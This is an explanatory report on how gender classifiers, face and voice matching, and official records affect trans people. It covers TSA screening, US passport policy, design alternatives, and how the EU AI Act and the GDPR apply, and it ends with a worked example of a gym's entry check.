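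In March 2022, TSA (2022) announced new software without the male and female settings. Congress had provided $18.6 million for it. Until the software was ready, officers were to use less invasive checks on some passengers whose scans showed an alarm in a sensitive area. GAO records that TSA finished installing the software at about 340 airports in June 2023, which removed the need for the male and female buttons. At about 20 airports where TSA checked the results, half as many passengers received a pat-down as in the previous year's assessment. The decrease continued through fiscal year 2024, and TSA planned further updates for 2026.

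The halving applies to passengers as a whole, and TSA gives no separate figure for trans travelers. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of travelers are trans, and that officers used to pat down 40% of them and 10% of everyone else, or 10.3% overall. If the new software cut the rate for everyone else to 4.8% but left the rate for trans travelers at 40%, the overall rate would halve to about 5.15%, while a trans traveler's risk would go from four times everyone else's to more than eight times. Removing the buttons probably helped trans travelers, since the buttons were a known cause of their alarms, but the published figure doesn't show it.

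GAO still listed as open its recommendation that TSA use the data to assess whether screening complies with TSA's rules against discrimination. TSA now records on one form whether a passenger has a disability. With a similar field for trans passengers, TSA could make this assessment for them, but officers would have to ask travelers or guess, and the form would leave a record of the answer. An anonymous survey after the checkpoint would avoid both problems.

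### Who carries out the search

US policy changed again in 2025, this time for the officers rather than the machines. On January 20, his first day in office, President Trump signed an executive order against what its title calls "Gender Ideology Extremism". The order defines sex as biological, fixed, and either male or female, and The Independent quotes its statement that sex "does not include the concept of 'gender identity'".

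In February 2025, the TSA stopped trans officers from carrying out pat-downs. Since 2021, it had assigned work according to officers' gender identity. Al Jazeera's *Lawsuit challenges US ban on transgender TSA officers conducting pat-downs* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, pat-downs depend on "both the traveller's and officer's biological sex". Trans officers also may not serve as the required witness to a private search.

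TSA told Fox News that it made the change to comply with the order, and that male officers would search male passengers and female officers would search female passengers. Both the old and new policies assume that travelers want to be searched by someone of their own sex, but they differ on what that means for trans officers. The government holds that a woman should not have to accept a search by someone born male, whatever that person's identity. Mittereder, a trans woman and TSA officer who screened passengers at Dulles airport near Washington, says she patted down countless women without one objection. In her lawsuit (*Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint*, 2026), she alleges that TSA bars her from core parts of her job and holds back her career solely because she is trans.

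The restriction is documented and its effect on Mittereder's career is alleged, but its effect on trans travelers is harder to trace. Read literally, the internal documents mean that a trans woman whose scan sets off an alarm should get a male officer. But an officer has no way to check her sex at birth and would presumably go by her appearance or identity document. Fewer alarms make this situation rarer, but when it happens it may be more distressing than under the old policy.

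### The sex marker on a passport

The same order told the State Department to issue passports and visas that show the holder's sex as the order defines it, so a trans woman's new passport would say "M". The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and Vaca (2026) describes the case in *Trump's State Department Admits to Investigating All Passport Applicants*. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy nationwide, and the department went back to issuing passports that matched trans people's gender. On November 6 the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order, so the government can enforce the policy while the case continues.

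The government argues that sex at birth is a fixed fact and that official documents should record it accurately. The Supreme Court's majority accepted a version of this argument, comparing sex at birth on a passport to country of birth. But a country of birth seldom surprises anyone who looks at the holder, while a border guard or hotel clerk who sees an "M" beside a woman's photograph can infer that she is probably trans. How she is treated then depends on that person and the country.

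The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14168* describes a February 2025 cable on visas directing consular officers to look for and revise discrepancies in sex markers.

Vaca, who writes an advocacy newsletter, also published details of the State Department's instructions to passport staff in October 2026. If an applicant's records suggest an earlier change of marker, staff review the department's files and decide the person's sex at birth on the balance of evidence. If they can't decide, they ask for documents from early life, such as hospital or school records. Vaca's headline exaggerates, because the quoted instructions don't require extra research without some sign of a change. But Vaca reports that some cis applicants have had to send additional documents or have received the wrong marker, as one would expect when staff search incomplete records for rare cases.

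None of this requires a gender classifier, but a classifier could make it worse. Suppose a border agency installed gates that compared the software's gender label for each traveler with the sex marker on their passport and sent mismatches to an officer. At the 2019 rates, the software would label about 87 of every 100 trans women "female". If their passports said "M", the gates would stop those 87 and let through the 13 whom the software had misgendered. More accurate software would stop more of these women. This is a prediction about a hypothetical design, but many operators already hold the photograph and sex field for each person that it would need.

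### Exposure through records and cameras

A system can harm trans people by revealing that they are trans, even if it never mislabels their gender. Face matching can do this by linking a current photograph to one from before transition, as the earlier dispute over YouTube videos showed. Old records can reveal it more simply. For example, the State Department database that passport staff consult holds each person's past applications and supporting evidence.

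Ordinary background checks carry the same risk. Law and Religion Australia describes a health worker in New South Wales, HGY, who applied for an internal transfer and received a standard request for any previous names. HGY's former names were recognizably female and the current ones male, so answering meant coming out. The person who asked knew HGY and was going to be on the interview panel. In September 2026 a tribunal found indirect discrimination and ordered the employer to pay A$35,000. The blog argues that the tribunal got the law wrong. The harassment HGY feared is a prediction, but the disclosure is not in doubt. An automated check that asks everyone for former names would force the same disclosure on far more people, and nobody would notice if a panel member knew the applicant.

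Software that tries to identify trans people directly would be a further step. In the closest published work in face analysis, Wu and colleagues added a non-binary label to a classifier so that it would stop misgendering non-binary people, but anyone who wanted to pick such people out of a crowd would need the same kind of label. Such software would probably flag mostly people who are neither trans nor non-binary, but its poor accuracy offers little protection. A trans person it flags correctly loses control over who knows they are trans, and a cis person it flags wrongly may have to prove their sex to a suspicious official.

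Several people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of surveillance, and one, a technologist, said the worst outcome would be software that could out and track any trans person. Another participant's fears included one about government jobs, which has since come closer to reality. TSA took duties away from trans officers, though it used a written directive, not surveillance technology. For now, the government's records seem to pose a more immediate risk of outing trans people than its cameras do.

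Face scanning by private businesses has also caused alarm. In 2026 several gay bars in San Francisco's Castro district, including Badlands and Toad Hall, were scanning customers' faces with AI-assisted software. Those two bars used Patronscan. The Advocate's *San Francisco gay bars back off AI-assisted face scanning technology* (2026) reports that the scanning angered LGBTQ+ customers, since many people go to such bars because they aren't publicly out. In August the director of operations at Badlands and Toad Hall said both were "pausing" Patronscan while they reviewed their security, and that staff would check identity documents by hand. Managers at a third bar, The Mix, defended their software as a way to keep customers safe and said there had been no fights or vandalism.

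The benefit and the harm are both uncertain here. A period without fights doesn't show that the scanner prevented any, since most bars have few fights anyway and the report doesn't compare the period with earlier years. The complaints were about what could happen to the data, and the report describes no leak or outing. The danger depends mainly on what the system stores and who can access it. A doorman who glances at a trans woman's license learns her old name but will probably soon forget it. If a system kept her face, legal name and the times of her visits, an employer, relative or court that obtained those records could learn that she is trans and goes to gay bars.

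## Choosing to redesign, replace or remove a system

When two bars in San Francisco's Castro district paused their face scanners, staff could still check identity documents by hand. Operators whose software fails trans people often have a similar alternative. The best choice depends on what the software is for, and sometimes operators can stop collecting gender.

### What the purpose needs

Many systems that record gender don't need it. A bank only needs to know whether a caller owns the account. A telephone menu that greets callers as "sir" or "madam" could say "hello" instead. An advertiser that shows salad to women and meat to men is using gender to guess what they want to eat.

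In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to train tickets. The French association Mousse had complained that the ticket seller SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they booked. The court held that a company doesn't need a customer's title to sell a ticket, because it can address everyone in neutral terms.

If the purpose does need gender, the person may be able to state it. Sanchez and colleagues argue that asking is the only way to know. A form can also accept answers that no classifier could work out from a face, and Facebook has offered dozens of gender options since 2014. The wording of the question still matters. Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, makes participants choose the male or female entry on their official document, although some countries also issue documents marked X. But it asks about gender identity and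 trans history separately, so researchers can use the question that fits their study.

Someone might still want a gender classifier in three cases. Asking people their gender is impossible with archive photographs and impractical with passers-by, and some operators can ask but won't believe the answer.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti would keep classifiers but give the person being classified the final say. They start from everyday conversation, citing a Canadian survey in which 59% of non-binary people and 25% of trans men and women said that others misgendered them daily. A person who is misgendered can object, and the speaker can apologize and use the right pronoun from then on. A trans man who hoped to pass as a man has still learned that he didn't, but he can see that the speaker respects his answer, and existing classifiers have no similar way to show this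 respect.

Quaresmini and Zanotti's design adds one step to an ordinary gender classifier. The app shows its guess and asks the user to leave a box blank if the guess is right, or to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary" if it is wrong. If the user types nothing within five seconds, or types anything not on the list, the app keeps its guess. Developers can add to the list. They have built a preliminary prototype but have not published any results from it.

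The default is a weakness because the app treats a lack of response as agreement with the software's guess. Suppose 1,000 trans men use the app and it mislabels 295 of them, the average rate in the 2019 audit. If 200 type a correction in time, the other 95 get a wrong label that they appear to have confirmed. Someone who types "genderqueer" also gets the software's guess. Recording "not stated" in both cases would avoid this.

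Quaresmini and Zanotti respond to the objection that the app could have asked users their gender by arguing that respecting people's identities justifies a slower and less automatic system. They also hope that users who consent will supply photographs and corrections for better training data, so that accuracy for non-binary people will rise from zero. That hope is hard to reconcile with their premise that no one can infer gender from a face. The software might learn from more photographs which hairstyles are common among the non-binary people who sent them, but it would still misjudge everyone else.

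They express the usefulness of a classifier over time as a ratio:

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

Here A is accuracy and L is how incomplete the list of labels has become as people's words for gender change. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while incompleteness rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The ratio falls from 8 to 7.5, so a more accurate classifier can become less useful. Quaresmini and Zanotti don't explain how to measure incompleteness, and they leave testing the formula to later research.

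Correcting a label can also reveal that a person is trans. On her own phone, a trans woman can fix it privately. At a shop kiosk with colleagues beside her, she has to either draw attention to the mistake or let it stand. Quaresmini and Zanotti concede that the design realistically suits only phone apps, such as shopping and social media, and that making marginalized people do the correcting may itself be unjust. An operator who uses this design should overwrite the system's guess with the correction, because a database that keeps both is a list of people whose stated gender differed from the guess, many of whom will be trans.

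The mechanism fails when the operator distrusts the user. Quaresmini and Zanotti imagine an underground garage with spaces near the entrance reserved for women, where a man could falsely change his label to get one. They answer that operators should never use a classifier to grant or refuse a service or advantage. People would then have no reason to lie about their label. This rules out the entry check on the app that excluded Roxanne Tickle, and also a machine that sells women discounted bus tickets on March 8.

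That answer is consistent, but it leaves few uses for the correction mechanism. An operator willing to accept a correction could have accepted the person's own statement, and an unwilling operator has no reason to offer a correction button. The best remaining use is as a stopgap in an app whose owner can't yet remove the classifier.

### More labels, or no label

Adding a "non-binary" option to a form lets non-binary people answer truthfully, but a gender classifier with that label has to decide who looks non-binary, which is probably impossible. No one has shown that such a label, like the one Wu and colleagues added, works on people who weren't in the training images.

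A developer could instead let the software return no label when it is unsure. Suppose it labels 70 of 100 trans men "male" and 30 "female", and the developer withholds every label with a share below 90%. If this removes 10 of the right labels and 15 of the wrong ones, 75 men still get a label and 15 of those labels are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 20%. Among 100 cis men, the same rule might withhold only four labels. (The effects of the rule are invented.)

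Whether withholding a label helps depends on what happens to the people who don't get one. If an advertising screen shows them a general advertisement, they lose nothing. If a gate sends them to a guard, the guard will stop trans men about six times as often as cis men. Withholding labels does not help the 15 men whom the software confidently mislabels.

### Voices without gender labels

Speech software often uses gender as a rough description of how a voice sounds. Netzorg and colleagues, whose three voice teachers could produce almost any gender prediction at will, propose describing the sound directly by its pitch, resonance and weight. They suggest simple measurements as a starting point: average pitch, the average of the first three formants for resonance, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio for weight. (This ratio compares the regularly repeating part of a voice with the noise in it.)

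Researchers tested measurements of vocal pitch, resonance and weight by ranking pairs of recordings in which the same teacher had used different levels of one of these qualities. The measurements ranked 91.7% of pairs correctly for pitch, 71.5% for resonance and 62.3% for weight, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing model built to rate resonance and weight got 49.5% for resonance and 62.5% for weight. The pitch measurement is therefore ready for uses such as a catalog of synthetic voices, but the weight measurement is not.

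Dropping the gender label doesn't hide gender, because anyone who has the pitch and resonance can still guess it. In *Hiding Speaker's Sex in Speech Using Zero-Evidence Speaker Representation*, Noé, Miao and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the information from the sound itself. Their system separates a recording into its words, its pitch and an embedding that describes the speaker. It adjusts the pitch to a level and spread midway between the averages for men and women, then builds new speech from the three parts.

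The embedding takes more work. A network rearranges it so that its first number contains all the evidence about sex, in this form:

first number = log (probability of this voice if male / probability of this voice if female)

The system sets this number to zero and reverses the rearrangement. Zero means the voice fits a man and a woman equally well, so hearing it should not help a listener guess which one is speaking. If 60% of a company's callers are women, someone who hears a protected call should still put the chance that the caller is a woman at 60%.

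The researchers tested this on 35 women and 34 men reading aloud. The table gives equal error rates for sex classification and speaker verification, and the word error rate for transcription. A classifier that guessed at random would have an equal error rate of 50%.

| Version of the recording | Sex classifier | Sex classifier trained on protected speech | Transcription | Verification, women | Verification, men |
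|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.67% | – | 4.02% | 8.15% | 1.13% |
| Rebuilt, nothing hidden | 4.32% | 4.01% | 4.79% | 9.42% | 7.18% |
| Only the pitch changed | 6.30% | 4.36% | 4.43% | 9.36% | 1.26% |
| Sex hidden | 28.99% | 24.13% | 4.81% | 13.22% | 9.85% |

Changing only the pitch hid almost nothing about the speaker's sex. The full method hid a good deal, but a classifier trained on protected speech still identified sex correctly about three times in four. Nearly all the extra transcription errors, and most of the loss in verification accuracy for men, came from rebuilding the speech rather than from hiding sex, so better synthesis might remove them. The method therefore suits a dictation app that disguises a voice before sending it to a server, but not a bank that has to recognize its customers by voice.

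Noé and colleagues also asked 19 people to rate how male or female the voices sounded. The average was close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. The test speakers were labeled only as male or female, so the results can't show how well the method protects trans speakers. The method is meant to make every voice sound neutral, so it doesn't help a trans woman who wants listeners to hear her as a woman.

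### Replacing the check

An operator who replaces a gender classifier with self-declaration accepts that some people may lie. If the answer only determines how the system addresses users, they gain nothing by lying. If it gives access to a service reserved for certain genders, false claims are possible, but a selfie classifier is also easy to cheat if the user can hold up a friend's photograph. Linking each account to a name and a payment card gives the operator a way to act on complaints.

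For face and voice matching, the equivalent fix is re-enrollment, which replaces the stored photograph or recording with a newer one. In the earlier example, a bank with a threshold of 0.70 rejected a trans woman because her selfie, (3, 0, 0), scored 0.67 against a photograph taken two years before, (2, 2, 1). Suppose she also took a selfie halfway through those two years, (3, 1, 1), which has a length of about 3.32.

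halfway selfie against the original: (6 + 2 + 1) / (3 × 3.32) = 0.90

final selfie against the halfway one: (9 + 0 + 0) / (3 × 3.32) = 0.90

If the bank stores the halfway selfie as her new reference, it accepts her throughout. Real faces won't change this neatly, but a newer reference should usually help. The best time to update it is while the old one still matches her.

If customers can replace their reference photo, a thief holding an unlocked phone could enroll their own face and lock the owner out. Updating the photo automatically after every successful login is riskier, because a single false match could replace the owner's face with the impostor's. A bank can reduce the risk by asking for a second proof of identity before any change, alerting the customer at an address already on file, and delaying large payments for a day or two. It should also delete the old photo once the delay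 has passed, since keeping it preserves a record of the customer's transition.

Re-enrollment comes too late for someone the system already rejects. That person needs another way to prove their identity, and an attacker can use it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a face check accepts one impostor in 1,000 and a staff member checking identity documents accepts one in 50. An impostor can fail the selfie on purpose and try the staff member, so the account is only as safe as the document check. This applies to every customer's account, whether or not the customer is trans.

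A document check may fail the same people as the face check, because the document may show an old name or photograph. A passkey, which is a secret stored on the customer's device, doesn't depend on face, voice or gender, but the customer can lose the device. A bank could require any two of a known device, a one-time code and a review by trained staff. This would make the fallback harder to abuse without making trans customers rely on an outdated photograph.

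### Withdrawing the label

In February 2020 Google told developers by email that its Cloud Vision service would stop labeling people in images "man" or "woman" and would use "person" instead. The company reasoned that appearance does not reveal gender and that the labels could reinforce unfair bias. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that inferred emotions and attributes such as gender, age, hair and make-up. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft cited the danger of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services.

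Microsoft kept an exception for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Such uses are a serious argument against complete removal, because sighted people see who is in a room and make guesses about them, and a blind person may want the same information. But the app would still misgender some of the people it described. A description such as "a person with long hair and a red scarf" would avoid that, but it would be less like what a sighted person would think.

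Amazon kept a gender field after both withdrawals, and surgeons used it in a study published in 2024. Amazon told customers in its documentation that the label describes appearance, not gender identity, and advised against using it for decisions about a person's rights or access to services. Such advice is easy for a vendor to give, but customers can ignore it. Removing the field prevents them from using it, although they could still ask a vision-language model to infer gender. Buyers should therefore get a written list of everything a product currently infers about a person, including image labels and any fields that the app doesn't display.

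### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some software that sorts people by their biometric data, meaning data taken from the body or behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers systems that sort individuals to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or gender identity.

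The Act also sets stricter requirements for systems on its high-risk list. The list includes biometric categorization by sensitive traits, which the Act ties to Article 9(1) of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That article covers traits such as health and ethnic origin but not gender, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave ordinary gender classifiers off the list. The draft's examples of unlisted systems include software that infers customers' gender from their typing to personalize advertisements, and a border camera that estimates travelers' age and gender. The camera could become high-risk under a different heading if officials used its results to assess the risk a traveler posed.

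Software that tried to identify trans people is harder to classify. If it worked by detecting hormone treatment, it would presumably infer health data and so count as high-risk. A lawyer could perhaps also argue that it infers something about a person's sex life and is therefore banned. The draft is not binding, and its chapter on biometrics doesn't discuss trans people. The final version is due at the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

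The bans have applied since February 2025 and most other rules since August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for systems on this high-risk list were also due to apply in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 27 moved them to December 2, 2027. The delay does not affect ordinary gender classifiers if the draft's interpretation stands.

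Gender classifiers do fall under one duty, which requires anyone who uses biometric categorization to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. But according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, users of these systems need not explain their purpose. A shop could put up a sign about biometric categorization without mentioning that its cameras sort customers by gender.

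The GDPR may give trans people more practical help. It treats gender as ordinary personal data, so an operator still needs a legal basis, must not collect more than the purpose requires, and must correct mistakes. Hungary had registered an Iranian refugee, a trans man, as female. In March 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in his case that an authority must correct an inaccurate gender entry and may ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes a ruling that data counts as sensitive if processing it can reveal a sensitive trait. A record that pairs a classifier's label of "male" with a customer's stated gender of "woman" might qualify, though no court appears to have decided this.

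### Calls for a ban

The LGBT+ campaign group All Out has petitioned for a ban on software that recognizes gender or sexual orientation. In 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies asked lawmakers to ban automated recognition of human features in public places and the use of biometrics to sort people by gender. The EU's final AI Act banned inferring sexual orientation but not gender.

The argument for a ban is that better accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Sanchez and colleagues point out that software that perfectly detected sex recorded at birth would out trans people. People also can't object to a classifier they don't know about, so relying on individual complaints protects only those who find out.

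The case against a ban is partly practical. Quaresmini and Zanotti doubt that a complete ban is feasible when companies have strong commercial reasons to use the technology, though they don't defend it. A broad ban could also stop useful work that the AI Act allows, such as labelling lawfully acquired biometric data to check whether a training set represents different groups fairly. The makers of general-purpose models would struggle to comply, because a model that can describe a photograph can usually guess gender too. People who want single-sex services to follow sex recorded at birth may object that a ban removes a tool for enforcing that rule, although current classifiers respond to appearance and enforce it badly.

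A narrower law could forbid using a gender label inferred from a face or voice to decide a person's access, price or treatment. This would make the limit that Quaresmini and Zanotti propose for operators a legal duty. It would cover selfie checks and ticket machines but not research or dataset checks. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on selling the software, because an inspector would have to find out what each operator did with the label.

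### A gym's entry check

Suppose a gym in an EU country has 2,000 members and no staff at night. A vendor offers an app that compares a selfie taken at the door with the member's sign-up photograph. For an extra fee, the app will restrict the gym's weekly women's evening to people whose faces it labels "female".

The manager starts with the women's evening, the only part that needs gender. If the gym welcomes trans women, a classifier with the error rates found in the 2019 audit would refuse about one in eight of them. If the gym admits only people recorded female at birth, the same classifier would admit about seven in eight trans women and also refuse a few cis women. The classifier doesn't suit either policy, so the manager declines it. The sign-up form instead explains who the evening is for and asks whether the member wants access. A man could lie, and some women will find the rule too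 weak. The manager can cancel his membership after a complaint or put a staff member on the door that evening, but the staff member would also judge by appearance.

The manager then asks why the gym needs faces at all. The answer is that some members lend their phones to friends. Each member visits about eight times a month. If the face check wrongly rejects 1% of visits, an ordinary member has about an 8% chance of at least one rejection in a month. If it rejects 30% of visits by a trans man whose sign-up photograph predates testosterone, his chance is 94%, and at night nobody is there to let him in. (Both rates are invented.)

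The alternative is a code on the member's phone that changes every 30 seconds. A friend can't use a screenshot of it, but could still borrow the phone. If 40 members lend their phones and every friend would otherwise pay €30 a month, the gym loses €1,200 a month. The actual loss is smaller, since most of the friends would probably never join. The manager makes the code the normal way in and keeps the face check, which uses a camera at the door, as an option for members who don't like carrying a phone.

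The law also gives the gym reasons to offer the code and remove the gender label. The European Commission draft treats a face check that members knowingly use to enter premises as outside the high-risk list, so the vendor would not face the stricter duties even after December 2027. But under the GDPR, a face template used to identify someone is sensitive data, and the gym would probably need explicit consent to use it. Members can't freely consent if refusing means they can't get in, so the gym needs the code anyway. Removing the gender label also means the gym doesn't have to announce that the system categorizes people by gender.

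Members who choose the camera can replace their photograph in the app at any time, after entering a code sent to their email address. They don't have to give a reason, and the app deletes the old photograph after 30 days. Members can change their name on the same screen. The contract requires the vendor to turn off gender analysis on its own servers, because hiding the gender label in the app would still leave it in the vendor's records.

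The manager would like to test the camera on trans members first, but the gym has too few. Even if 20 volunteers all got in on the first attempt, the true rejection rate could be as high as 14%. So the manager asks the vendor for the camera's false rejection rate at the gym's threshold on photographs taken several years apart, and logs every refusal at the door. If few members are using the camera after three months, the gym can cancel it and keep the code.
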